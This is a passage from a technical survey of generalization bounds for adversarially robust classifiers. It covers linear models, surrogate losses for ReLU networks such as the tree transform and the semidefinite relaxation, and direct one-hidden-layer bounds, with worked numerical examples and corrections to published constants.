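| p = ∞ | 0.1 | 23.5 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, p = 1 satisfies the rule and has no dimension factor, but its attack term is ten times that of p = 2 and even larger than that of p = ∞, which breaks the rule. For any fixed classifier, the attack term is smallest at p = r*, because A‖w‖p is at least the ℓr* norm of w, with equality at p = r*. The best match to an attack is therefore its dual norm.

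An unmatched weight norm can still give a smaller total bound if its standard term is small enough. Under the ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the total is 12.0 for the matched norm, p = 1, and 9.8 for p = 2. The ℓ1 ball gives the smaller bound only for radii above about 0.35, which is more than the typical pixel value.

The standard terms in the table come from bounds by Awasthi and colleagues, and the previous section gave the one for p = 1. For p ≥ 2, the bound is W/n times a norm of the data, computed by taking the ℓ2 norm of each pixel's values over the n images and then the ℓq norm of the d results. For p between 1 and 2, the bound has an extra factor of about √(q/e). Older bounds for p between 1 and 2 took the norms in the opposite order, first over the pixels of each image and then over the images, which never gives a smaller result.

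### Constraining two norms at once

A class need not be a single ball. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, limited the ℓ2 norm of the weights to M₂ and their ℓr* norm to a separate constant M. Their method replaces each classifier with a transformed one whose ordinary loss equals the adversarial loss of the original. For a linear classifier, this just subtracts ε‖w‖ from the margin. If every training input has ℓ2 norm at most R, they obtain

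Rad(F̃) ≤ M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n)

For the classifier with 100 equal weights, M₂ = 1 and M = 10. If the images have size 8.4, the bound under the ℓ∞ attack is (8.4 + 0.5)/√n, or 8.9/√n. This is smaller than both single-norm bounds, 12.0/√n and 9.8/√n, because the ℓ2 constraint controls the standard term and the ℓ1 constraint controls the attack term. A practitioner can control both terms by using both penalties.

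Khim and Loh's classifiers also have an intercept, a constant added to the output, but the printed bound has no term for it. The bound holds when the intercept is fixed in advance. If the intercept can vary between −B and B, it adds at most B/√n to the bound.

Their formula does not depend explicitly on the dimension, and they conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization error. Yin and colleagues stress an unavoidable dimension dependence. The two results are consistent because the formula treats M as a constant, while M itself can grow with the dimension. If the only constraint on the class is ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, then under an ℓ∞ attack M must be as large as √d·M₂, which reintroduces the factor √d. The bound avoids this factor if M can remain small as the number of pixels grows, which depends on the data.

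Khim and Loh also proposed to train linear classifiers by minimizing the worst-case hinge loss, which is the sum over the training examples of

max( 0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖ )

where b is the intercept and the norm is again the ℓr* norm. This problem is convex, so standard solvers find its minimum. The formula also shows how adversarial training differs from adding a penalty on the weights. The norm appears inside the maximum, so an example whose worst-case margin already exceeds 1 contributes nothing, and neither does its share of the penalty. A separate penalty remains in force even when the classifier fits every attacked example.

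### The number of classes

The multi-class bound of Yin and colleagues has a factor of K^(3/2). They bound the complexity of a maximum over K rival classes by a sum of K complexities, which contributes a factor of K. The remaining √K arises because the penalty ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ depends on the true class y, so they bound the examples of each class separately. A class with n_y examples contributes √n_y, and these square roots add up to at most √(Kn).

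Khim and Loh obtain a linear dependence on K. If the weight vector of every class has ℓ2 norm at most M₂ and ℓr* norm at most M, the complexity part of their bound is

(8K/γ) · M₂R/√n + (4K/γ) · εM/√n

The drawback of the transformation is that it makes the training term larger. It lets the attacker pick a different perturbation for each class, so an ℓ∞ attack lowers the correct score by ε‖w_y‖₁ and raises a rival score by ε‖w_k‖₁. A real attacker must use one perturbation for all classes, which changes the difference between two scores by at most ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁. With w_y = (1, 1), w_k = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, a real attack lowers the margin by at most 0.1, but the transformation lowers it by 0.3. The transformation overstates the drop in margin because it counts the weight the two classes share twice, when that weight should cancel.

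For the MNIST setting used earlier (ten classes, ε = 0.1, ℓ2 norms of at most 1), the attack contributions are as follows.

| Bound | Attack contribution |
|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, as printed | 0.72/γ |
| Yin and colleagues, constant from their proof | 1.45/γ |
| Khim and Loh | 0.46/γ |

The second row differs from the first because the printed theorem omits a factor of 2. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by an expression with the constant 2WK/γ, and the margin bound then multiplies this complexity by 2.

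None of these bounds is informative at γ = 1. The standard term in Khim and Loh's bound is about 2.7/γ on its own, so the bound on the error can fall below 1 only if γ exceeds 2.7. Khim and Loh suggest that a covering-number argument might remove the factor K.

### When the matched norm is the wrong choice

The MNIST experiment with an ℓ1 penalty in the previous section gives limited evidence for the rule. Yin and colleagues ran each setting ten times but did not try an ℓ2 penalty, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from matching the norm and how much from regularization in general.

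Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compare the two norms in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, first in theory. They assume that some fixed weight vector w* classifies every input correctly under attack. If W is the ℓp norm of w* and γ is the smallest worst-case margin of w*, the class contains a classifier with zero training loss, so only the complexity terms are left to compare.

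Their comparison depends on sparsity. A vector is dense if all its d entries are of order 1, and k-sparse if k entries are of order 1 and the rest are zero. The table shows how the bounds grow under ℓ∞ attacks, omitting constants and a common factor of 1/√n.

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 ball | ℓ2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
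| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

The ℓ1 ball is clearly better when a few pixels determine the label and the images are dense, even without an attack. When the true weights are dense and the images are sparse, the ℓ2 ball is better at every attack radius. The dimension factor in the ℓ2 bound doesn't remove this advantage, because an ℓ1 ball needs a radius √d times larger to contain dense weights. So an ℓ1 penalty is not always the right response to an ℓ∞ attack.

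In the last row, the attack changes which weight norm gives the smaller bound. The two bounds are similar at ε = 0 up to constants and logarithms, and the ℓ2 bound grows faster with ε. Those constants and logarithms still matter at realistic sizes. With d = 784, k = 16 and non-zero entries equal to 1, the bounds (times √n) are about 61 + 8ε for the ℓ1 ball and 16 + 56ε for the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ1 bound is therefore smaller only when ε exceeds about 0.95, where the attack can erase nearly all of a pixel's signal. At 78,400 pixels, this threshold falls to about 0.11.

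Tsilivis and colleagues omit γ from their bound. Halving w* would then halve the complexity terms without changing any predictions, so the scale of w* must be fixed first. Dividing those terms by γ removes the dependence on scale, and because γ is the same for both norms, it does not affect how they compare.

### The norm that training selects

Most people who train a robust classifier do not constrain its weights. When many classifiers fit the data perfectly, the training algorithm still ends at one of them. An algorithm's tendency to reach certain solutions rather than others, without any penalty in the loss, is called its implicit bias. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies this bias for linear classifiers trained with a family of algorithms called steepest descent.

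At each step, steepest descent moves in the direction of ℓp length 1 along which the loss falls fastest. For p = 2 this is ordinary gradient descent. For p = 1 it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. For p = ∞ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

The theorem assumes that some linear classifier is correct on every training example under attack, and that training minimizes the sum of exp(−worst-case margin) with infinitely small steps. As training time goes to infinity, the direction of w then approaches a solution of

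minimize ‖w‖p subject to worst-case margin ≥ 1 on every training example

A norm appears because of the exponential loss. This loss can approach 0 only if the weights grow without limit, and once they are large, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the loss. The fastest way to reduce the loss for a given amount of movement is then to raise the smallest margin relative to the norm used to measure the algorithm's steps. An earlier result by Li and colleagues covers gradient descent, and the new theorem extends it to every p ≥ 1 and every ℓr attack.

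For example, suppose the training point x = (2, 1) has label +1 and is under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε. If the weights are non-negative, the worst-case margin is (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

- At ε = 0, gradient descent ends in the direction (2, 1) and coordinate descent in the direction (1, 0).
- At ε = 0.5, the margin is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂. Gradient descent ends in the direction (3, 1), and coordinate descent is unchanged.
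- From ε = 1 up to the largest feasible radius, 2, both algorithms end in the direction (1, 0).

The attack moves the solution of gradient descent towards the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues describe this as minimizing ‖w‖p plus λ times the ℓr* norm, subject to ordinary margins of at least 1, where λ grows with ε. At the largest radius for which the training set is still separable, every algorithm in the family reaches the same solution, so the choice of algorithm matters most at intermediate radii.

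Gradient descent selects the ℓ2 norm even without an explicit ℓ2 constraint, so under ℓ∞ attacks the bound for its solution includes a factor of √d. Steepest descent in the ℓr* norm selects the matched norm instead.

The parameterization of the model can have the same effect as the algorithm. A diagonal linear network computes (a² − b²)·x, where a and b are vectors of d parameters, squared coordinatewise. It can represent exactly the linear classifiers. Gradient descent on a and b favours a small sum of their squares. For a given weight w_j, the smallest possible value of a_j² + b_j² is |w_j|, reached when one of a_j and b_j is 0. Summed over the coordinates, this is the ℓ1 norm of w. Gradient descent on this network thus favours the same solutions as coordinate descent on the ordinary linear classifier, although the proof guarantees only a stationary point of the ℓ1 problem, not its minimum.

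### Experiments with different algorithms

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data, with ℓ∞ attacks small enough that a linear classifier can fit every attacked training example. They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on diagonal networks.

With four non-zero true weights and dense inputs, the two methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm had a smaller generalization gap even without an attack. Their advantage grew when training and testing included an attack with a quarter of the largest feasible radius. With dense weights and sparse inputs, coordinate descent was no better than gradient descent under attack in some settings. Both results agree with the bounds.

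In the dense case, where both the weights and the inputs had 512 non-zero entries, all three methods generalized about equally well without an attack, as the bounds roughly predict. Under attack, the robust generalization gap of gradient descent exceeded that of the others by more than 20 points when training data were scarce. The bounds give the ℓ1 ball no advantage here, as Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge. The bounds thus predict some of the differences between norms but not the largest one in these simulations, so practitioners should also compare the norms on held-out data.

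Neural networks depart further from the linear rule. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two MNIST digits, 2 and 7, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. Sign descent and gradient descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent had 4.11 points higher robust test accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. In a linear model, sign descent would select the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which has the largest dimension factor in the first table. Gradient descent also showed robust overfitting in this experiment, while sign descent did not. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may come from an implicit bias that takes effect late in training, but they did not test this explanation separately.

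With convolutional networks on all ten digits, the order reversed and gradient descent generalized better. The difference grew as the training set shrank or the attack radius increased.

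## Surrogate losses for neural networks

An attack on a linear classifier lowers every margin by the same amount, ε times a norm of the weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so the first papers on their adversarial complexity replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate that involves no search over perturbed inputs, and bounded the surrogate's complexity instead.

### Why the worst input has no formula

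A hidden ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and the linear formula gives the worst perturbation. But an attack can switch units, and if m units are close to their thresholds, the attacker may have to compare up to 2^m linear functions. Yin and colleagues point out that even with one hidden layer, finding the worst perturbation means maximizing a non-concave function.

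A minimal example is f(x) = ρ(x) + ρ(−x) = |x|, where ρ is the ReLU function. Suppose the attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5. If the label is −1, the attacker raises f by moving x = 0.1 to 0.6 and x = −0.1 to −0.6. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers f, and the worst input for both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 is 0, which lies inside the permitted interval rather than at an endpoint. For this label, the margin falls by 0.1 at x = 0.1 and by 0.5 at x = 2. Because this penalty depends on the example, it no longer factors out of the signed sum in the Rademacher complexity.

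For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues later found bounds that need no surrogate. For deep networks, *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) still gives the maximum inside the adversarial loss as the reason their complexity is hard to bound.

### What a surrogate can bound

Suppose a surrogate is at least as large as the adversarial loss for every network and every example. If its values lie in [0, 1], the uniform bound applies to it like any other loss, and

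robust risk ≤ surrogate risk ≤ surrogate training loss + 2 · Rad(surrogate losses) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

This is a valid guarantee on robust test error. Nobody has to compute an exact attack to use it.

It is not a bound on the robust generalization gap, and Xiao and colleagues object to surrogates on this ground. Subtracting the robust training risk from both ends shows what is missing:

robust gap ≤ (surrogate training loss − robust training risk) + 2 · Rad(surrogate losses) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

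The complexity term does not control how far the surrogate exceeds the adversarial loss on the training set. In the extreme case, the constant loss 1 is never below the adversarial loss and has complexity 0, but the resulting bound is only that the robust risk is at most 1.

In a less extreme case, the robust training risk is 10%, the surrogate training loss is 45%, and the remaining terms add 5%. The robust risk is then at most 50%, so the gap is at most 40 points, of which 35 are the difference between the surrogate training loss and the robust training risk.

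The objection is correct for the complexity term, but the second inequality can still be evaluated numerically. The PGD training loss never exceeds the robust training risk, so it can replace that risk in the bracket without invalidating the inequality, and both quantities in the bracket can then be measured. Xiao and colleagues also object that adversarial training does not minimize the surrogate's training loss, so a network trained in the usual way may have a high surrogate loss.

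### The tree transform

Khim and Loh remove the maximum by giving the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. Take one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ v_j·ρ(a_j·x), where a_j holds the input weights of unit j and v_j is its output weight. A real attacker picks one perturbation for all units. The tree transform allows a separate perturbation for each unit, and each of these separate problems is linear. The worst perturbation for unit j shifts its input by ε times the ℓr* norm of a_j, where r* is the dual exponent of the attack norm. The result is

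Tf(x, y) = Σ v_j · ρ( a_j·x − y·sgn(v_j)·ε‖a_j‖ )

When the correct label is +1, the attacker pushes units with positive output weight down and units with negative output weight up. More freedom can only help the attacker, so y·Tf is at most the worst-case margin, and any non-increasing loss evaluated at y·Tf is at least the adversarial loss.

For deeper networks, the proof repeats this step layer by layer, moving the supremum inside each layer and giving each unit its own copy of the perturbation, until only the linear first layer is left. The paths from the first hidden layer to the output then form a tree, and each path has its own perturbation, whose sign depends on the product of the weights' signs along the path.

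The tree transform can overestimate how much an attack lowers the margin. Consider f(x) = 2ρ(x) − ρ(x), which equals ρ(x). At x = 1 with label +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.9, a drop of 0.1. The tree transform lowers the first unit to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, a drop of 0.3.

The theorem covers networks with l weight matrices and increasing, 1-Lipschitz activations that map 0 to 0. For each layer j after the first, let α_j bound the ℓ1 norm of every row of the weight matrix. In the first layer, let M₂ bound the Frobenius norm and M the ℓr* norm of every row. If every input has ℓ2 norm at most R, then

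Rad(tree-transformed networks) ≤ α₂ ··· α_l · (M₂R + Mε) · ( √(2(l−1)·log 2) + 1 ) / √n

The proof removes the layers one at a time, starting from the top. Each layer contributes its factor α_j and a factor of 2, but the proof works with the exponential of the signed sum and takes a logarithm at the end, so the factors of 2 contribute order √l instead of 2^l. This technique fails for the true adversarial loss because removing a layer changes the worst input. In the transformed network, the inputs stay fixed and the perturbation is an explicit shift in the first layer, so removing the layers leaves the linear problem of the earlier sections.

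The dimension dependence is also the linear one: under an ℓ∞ attack, M can contain a factor of √d.

Consider 100 hidden units, each with weights of 1/28 on all 784 pixels, and output weights with a total absolute value of 10. For images of size 8.4, ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the bound on the complexity of the margins is 7.7. The proof only uses the largest ℓ2 norm of a row, which is 1 here, while the Frobenius norm is 10. Replacing the Frobenius norm with the largest row norm lowers the bound to 1.0, a quarter of which is due to the attack. A ramp loss with γ = 10 would divide the bound by 10. With K classes, the factor in front of the complexity becomes 8K/γ, as in Khim and Loh's linear bound.

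They also give a version in terms of the ordinary training loss, for the cross-entropy. The extra term is

ε · M · α₂ ··· α_l · (average slope of the loss at the transformed outputs)

It is small when the transformed network classifies most training examples confidently. The product in front is the most the transform can change any output. In the example it is 0.1 × 28 × 10 = 28, a third of the largest output such a network can produce on an image of size 8.4.

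The published corollary equates the robust risk with the risk of the transformed network, but the preceding proposition proves only that the robust risk is at most the transformed network's risk. If the two were equal, the surrogate's generalization gap would be much more informative about the robust gap than it is.

Evaluating Tf with Khim and Loh's formula takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the network. A path's perturbation depends on the path only through a sign, so each hidden unit takes just two values, its highest and its lowest, which can be passed up through the layers. Researchers in certified robustness call this procedure interval bound propagation. Khim and Loh instead count one perturbation for each path, so the number grows with the product of the layer widths, and they call the computation prohibitive for large networks.

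### The semidefinite relaxation

Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed for certifying networks with one hidden layer against ℓ∞ attacks. It bounds how steep the network can be at any input.

Let v now hold the output weights of a wrong class minus those of the correct class, so that g(x) = Σ v_j·ρ(a_j·x) is the amount by which the wrong class leads. An ℓ∞ attack can raise g by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient. Wherever the gradient exists, it is the sum of v_j·a_j over the units that are on. Write G for the matrix whose row j is v_j·a_j, and let every pattern of on and off units count, including patterns that no input produces. The largest ℓ1 norm is then at most

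max over t and s of ½ · Σ_j (1 + s_j) · (G_j·t)

where G_j is row j of G, t has d coordinates and s has one for each hidden unit, all between −1 and 1. The vector t picks out the signs that turn a sum into an ℓ1 norm, and (1 + s_j)/2 is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off.

This is a quadratic function of the long vector (1, t, s). Maximizing it exactly over all the signs is a hard combinatorial problem. The relaxation replaces the products of pairs of entries by the entries of a matrix P that is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) with diagonal entries of at most 1. Every vector of signs gives such a matrix, so the maximum can only rise, and the new problem is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The inequality is

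max over x′ of g(x′) ≤ g(x) + (ε/4) · max over P of ⟨Q, P⟩

where ⟨Q, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Yin and colleagues print Q in the following blocks, written here in terms of G, with **1** for a vector of ones.

| | constant | t | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | (G**1**)ᵀ |
| t | 0 | 0 | Gᵀ |
| s | G**1** | G | 0 |

The blocks of Q with G**1**, the row sums of G, are in the wrong place. The quadratic function above multiplies the constant by t, not by s, so the first row should have the column sums of G under t and 0 under s, and the first column should match. The printed version can violate the inequality. For example, let g(x) = ρ(x₁ − x₂), with x = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1. Moving to (1.1, −0.1) raises g by 0.2. The row sum of G = (1, −1) is 0, so the printed Q gives a maximum of 4, and the inequality bounds the rise by only 0.1. With the column sums, the maximum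 is 8 and the bound is 0.2, which equals the actual rise.

To turn the inequality into a loss, Yin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the clean margin and apply the ramp loss:

penalty = (ε/2) · max over classes k and signs z = ±1 of max over P of ⟨z·Q_k, P⟩

Q_k is the matrix for the output weights of class k alone. The factor ε/4 becomes ε/2 because the correct class and the wrong class are treated separately. With the corrected blocks, this loss is never below the adversarial 0–1 error.

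The penalty depends on the weights but not on the example, exactly like ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier. Its complexity therefore follows from the linear argument. The entries of P lie between −1 and 1, so ⟨Q_k, P⟩ is at most the sum of the absolute entries of Q_k, which is at most 4·Σ_j |v_j|·‖a_j‖₁ with v now the output weights of class k. Suppose the absolute values of all first-layer weights add up to at most b₁, and the ℓ2 norms of the classes' output weights add up to at most b₂. The penalty then lies between 0 and 2εb₁b₂. Multiplying by random signs, averaging, and including the factors 2 and 1/γ from the margin bound gives

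attack term = 2εb₁b₂ / (γ√n)

This is the term in their theorem, and the derivation is the same for the printed and the corrected matrix. In full, with spectral norms of at most s₁ and s₂ for the two layers, the bound on the robust error is the sum of

- the share of training examples whose clean margin minus the penalty is at most γ
- (1/γ) · (60·log n·log(2D)/n) · s₁s₂ · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2) · ‖X‖_F
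- the attack term and 4/(γn^(3/2))
- 3·√( log(2/δ)/(2n) )

Here D is the largest of the input dimension, the hidden width and the number of classes, and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set.

The attack term has no explicit power of d, but b₁ can grow with d, as it can for linear classifiers, and it also sums over the hidden units. For the 100 evenly spread units above, b₁ = 2,800. If ten classes each have output weights of ℓ2 norm 1, then b₂ = 10 and the attack term is about 23/γ. Bounding Σ_j |v_j|·‖a_j‖₁ directly for each class, instead of by b₁b₂, would give at most 0.23/γ for the same network.

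The second term is a bigger problem, and it has nothing to do with the attack. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and size 8.4, it is at least 470·s₁s₂/γ, because b₁ and b₂ cannot be smaller than the spectral norms of their layers. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed about 40·s₁s₂, so the first term is 1 if γ is above that value, and the second is more than 11 if γ is below it. The bound is therefore vacuous for every one-hidden-layer network on a dataset the size of MNIST, but it still shows how the error scales with the weights.

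### The ℓ1 penalty on a four-layer network

The theorem suggests an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer. Yin and colleagues tried ℓ1 regularization on a ReLU network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They trained it with PGD plus the penalty on the whole MNIST training set, rather than the 1,000 images used in their linear experiments, then measured the error under PGD on the training and test sets. The robust generalization gap fell as the penalty coefficient rose.

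The result supports the advice more than the theorem. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, but the network tested has four layers, and the experiment used PGD instead of the semidefinite surrogate for both training and testing. As in the linear case, the gap can also shrink because the model fits the attacked training images less well.

### The loss at a one-step attack

The third surrogate comes from Gao and Wang, in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (2021). They evaluate the loss at a single, explicitly defined input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss according to the gradient at the clean input:

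x_FGSM = x + ε · sgn(gradient of the loss at x)

The FGSM input is the worst permitted input for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a network. Because it is always a permitted input, the FGSM loss never exceeds the adversarial loss. The other two surrogates are upper bounds on the adversarial loss.

Gao and Wang bound the complexity of FGSM losses for deep networks through the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. Gao's Purdue University dissertation, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, explains the rank condition. If some layer's matrix has low rank k, the output of every later layer depends on only k numbers. The deep network is then a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of k variables. A cover of all such functions does not depend on how many layers produced them, so the bound does not grow with depth. Gao also claims a better dependence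 on width than earlier bounds, and Gao and Wang checked the independence of depth on synthetic data.

The Lipschitz constant is a product of spectral norms, so it stays bounded only if the norms are kept near 1, as spectral normalization does by dividing each matrix by its largest singular value. Covers of Lipschitz functions also grow quickly with k. The logarithm of their size scales like (1/ζ)^k, so for k = 10, halving the distance ζ multiplies the logarithm by about 1,000.

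According to Xiao and colleagues, the proof also needs a stronger assumption, that the gradient of the loss has size at least some κ > 0 at every input, and κ is in the denominator of the bound. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so where the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip that sign and move a pixel by 2ε. The lower limit on the gradient prevents these jumps, but good classifiers tend to violate it. The ramp loss is flat for margins above γ, so its gradient there is 0. For the logistic loss, an example with margin 10 has a gradient about 0.00005 times that of the network's output. Because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network fits the data better, the bound grows.

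Even under this assumption, the FGSM loss supports neither claim. The uniform bound limits the expected FGSM loss on new data, but the robust risk is at least as large, so the bound does not limit it. For example, if the network is f(x) = |x| and the input is x = 0.1 with label +1 and ε = 0.5, FGSM moves the input to −0.4, which raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.4. With γ = 1, the clean loss is 0.9, the FGSM loss is 0.6 and the adversarial loss is 1. The bound does not limit the robust generalization gap either, because the FGSM loss may fall short of the adversarial loss by different amounts on training and test data.

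What the theorem does bound is the gap in performance against FGSM itself. Farnia, Zhang and Tse, in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018), take the same position openly. They prove separate bounds for three attack algorithms, two of them gradient methods with one step and with several. The complexity measure that they start from, for training without an attack, is

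(product of the layers' squared spectral norms) × (sum over layers of squared Frobenius norm / squared spectral norm)

Yin and colleagues call this setting weaker than their own, because the learner knows the attack algorithm in advance.

### How loose the surrogates are

The two valid surrogates are loose for different reasons, and neither is always tighter. For 2ρ(x) − ρ(x), where the true drop in margin is 0.1, the semidefinite inequality gives a bound of 0.2 because it includes the impossible case where only the first unit is on. The tree transform gives 0.3. For ρ(x − 5) at x = 0, the tree transform correctly gives no drop under an attack of radius 0.1, since the unit stays off. The semidefinite penalty is still positive because the network has a nonzero slope at other inputs.

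The difference can be large in wide networks. Suppose a network has 200 hidden units and random weights of +1 or −1 in both layers, and half of the units are on at a given image of 784 pixels. Let ε be small enough that no unit switches on or off.

| | Drop in margin, divided by ε |
|---|---|
| True worst case | about 6,300 |
| Semidefinite inequality, corrected | at most about 12,800 |
| Tree transform | 78,400 |

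The tree transform overstates the drop by a factor of about 12, and this factor grows like the square root of the number of active units. The contributions of different units mostly cancel in the true gradient, but the transform gives each unit its own perturbation, which prevents any cancellation. The semidefinite inequality keeps most of the cancellation and overstates the drop by a factor of at most about 2, or about 4 in the form with ε/2 that Yin and colleagues use in their loss. In general, replacing sign vectors with matrices increases the maximum by a factor of less than 1.8, by Grothendieck's inequality.

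Trained weights are not random, so these factors are only a guide. Training on the surrogate would favour weights for which it is tight, but training with PGD would not. Khim and Loh report no experiments, and Yin and colleagues trained and tested their four-layer network with PGD, so neither paper measures how loose its surrogate is on a trained network. Measuring this for the tree transform would take little compute, because the surrogate's training loss requires about two evaluations of the network per image. Subtracting the PGD training loss from it gives an upper limit on the looseness.

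## Direct bounds for one ReLU unit and one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues directly bounded the complexity of the true worst-case margins for a single ReLU unit and for networks with one hidden layer, so there is no need to measure how loose a surrogate is. Both bounds build on the linear case, but the network bound has an extra factor that grows with the number of weights.

### A single ReLU unit

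The unit computes ρ(w·x) with ‖w‖p ≤ W. Since ρ never decreases, the best attack is the same as for a linear classifier. With ‖w‖ again in the dual exponent of r, this gives

worst-case margin = y · ρ( w·x − yε‖w‖ )

A single ReLU unit is a poor classifier on its own because its output is never negative, so no example with label −1 can have a positive margin. It is useful here as a building block for networks.

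If an example has label +1 and ℓr norm at most ε, the attacker can move the input to the origin, where the unit outputs 0, its smallest possible output. The worst-case margin is then 0 for every choice of weights, so the example contributes nothing to the signed sum in the Rademacher complexity. An example with label −1 and norm at most ε stays in the sum, because the attacker raises the output to ρ(w·x + ε‖w‖), which depends on w. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the input x = (0.05, 0.02) with label −1 has a worst-case margin of −0.27 for weights (1, 1) and −0.05 for weights (−1, 0).

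Let T be the set of examples that remain. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU function and leaves the linear problem on T. The proof then gives

Rad(worst-case margins) ≤ (|T|/n) · Rad_T(F) + √(|T|/n) · εWA/(2√n)

where Rad_T(F) is the standard complexity of linear classifiers on T, and A = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)) is the dimension factor of the linear theorem.

The published theorem omits the factors |T|/n and √(|T|/n), which appear in the proof. Without |T|/n, the bound can get worse as examples drop out, because Rad_T(F) is an average over fewer points. If three quarters of the examples drop out and the rest have typical size, the standard term is half its full-sample value with this factor and twice that value without it.

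Few real examples drop out. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 removes an MNIST image only if no pixel is brighter than 0.1.

For the lower bound, fix a direction s with ‖s‖p = 1 and consider only the weights Bs, with B between 0 and W. The signed sum is proportional to B, so the best choice is B = W when the sum is positive and B = 0 when it is negative. The average is therefore half the mean absolute value of the sum, and Khintchine's inequality gives

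Rad(worst-case margins) ≥ W/(2√2·n) · max over s of √( Σ ρ(s·xᵢ − yᵢε‖s‖)² )

Awasthi and colleagues note that the dimension factor returns if many examples stay well above the unit's threshold. (Their formula for this case contains the number of such examples, but the proof gives its square root.) Images meet this condition, so the ReLU does not remove the dimension factor for them. For p = 2 and an ℓ∞ attack, if every coordinate of s is 1/√d, then ‖s‖₁ = √d. Pixel values are not negative, so every image with label −1 then contributes at least ε²d to the sum. If half the images have label −1, the complexity is at least εW√d/(4√n), which is half the attack term in the upper bound when no example drops out.

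### The general bound for one hidden layer

Let f(x) = Σ v_j·ρ(a_j·x) have m hidden units, with ‖a_j‖p ≤ W for each unit and output weights whose absolute values add up to at most Λ. The activation ρ can be any L-Lipschitz function with ρ(0) = 0. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but the sigmoid does not. If every training input has ℓr norm at most R, then

Rad(F̃) ≤ ( LWΛA(R + ε)/√n ) · ( 1 + √( m(d + 1)·log(36n) ) )

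The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite list of networks. A ball of radius B in D dimensions has a cover of at most (3B/δ)^D points at accuracy δ. Awasthi and colleagues set δ = B/(2√n), so the cover has at most (6√n)^D points. The network has md input weights and m output weights, so the list has at most (6√n)^(m(d+1)) networks.

By Hölder's inequality, the output at any attacked input x′ is at most LWΛ times the ℓq norm of x′, and that norm is at most A(R + ε). Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of N functions with values between −M and M by M·√(2 log N)/√n. Setting N to the length of the list gives the square-root term in the bound.

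It remains to bound the error of replacing a network by its nearest neighbour on the list. Two networks f and g have different worst inputs, but the proof can still compare them at one input. Suppose f has the larger worst-case margin, and let x_g be the worst input for g. The worst-case margin of f is at most its margin at x_g, so

worst-case margin of f − worst-case margin of g ≤ y·f(x_g) − y·g(x_g)

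Both networks on the right have the same input, so the difference is small when their weights are close. This error accounts for the 1 in the bound.

The published theorem has d(m + 1) instead of m(d + 1), because its proof treats the output weights as a vector with d entries instead of m. The theorem also gives the logarithm as log(36) in one place and log(9n) in another, while the last line of the proof gives log(36n).

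The bound depends on the input dimension through the factor A from the linear case, which a matched weight norm removes, and through a separate √d, which comes from counting the weights and remains for every choice of p. The hidden width enters the bound through the same count.

For the 100 evenly spread hidden units of the previous section, with W = 1, Λ = 10, n = 60,000 and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1, the bound on the complexity of the margins is about 1,350. If every image has ℓ2 norm 8.4, an attacked image has ℓ2 norm at most 8.4 + 2.8 = 11.2. Using this in place of A(R + ε), which is 30.8, lowers the bound to about 490. This is still vacuous, because no margin in this class can exceed 112, and the bound drops below 112 only with about 1.4 million training images. The tree-transform bound for the same network was 7.7, but it applies to a surrogate.

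Without an attack, such factors are avoidable. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) considers one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with output weights fixed at ±1/√m and a first layer of Frobenius norm at most B. Its bound is 2B/√n times the root mean square size of the inputs, with no factor for the width or the input dimension. The reason is that the signed sum splits by hidden unit:

Σᵢ σᵢ Σⱼ v_j·ρ(a_j·xᵢ) = Σⱼ v_j Σᵢ σᵢ·ρ(a_j·xᵢ)

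Each inner sum involves one unit and fixed inputs, so the contraction lemma applies. This argument fails under attack because each perturbed input depends on all the units.

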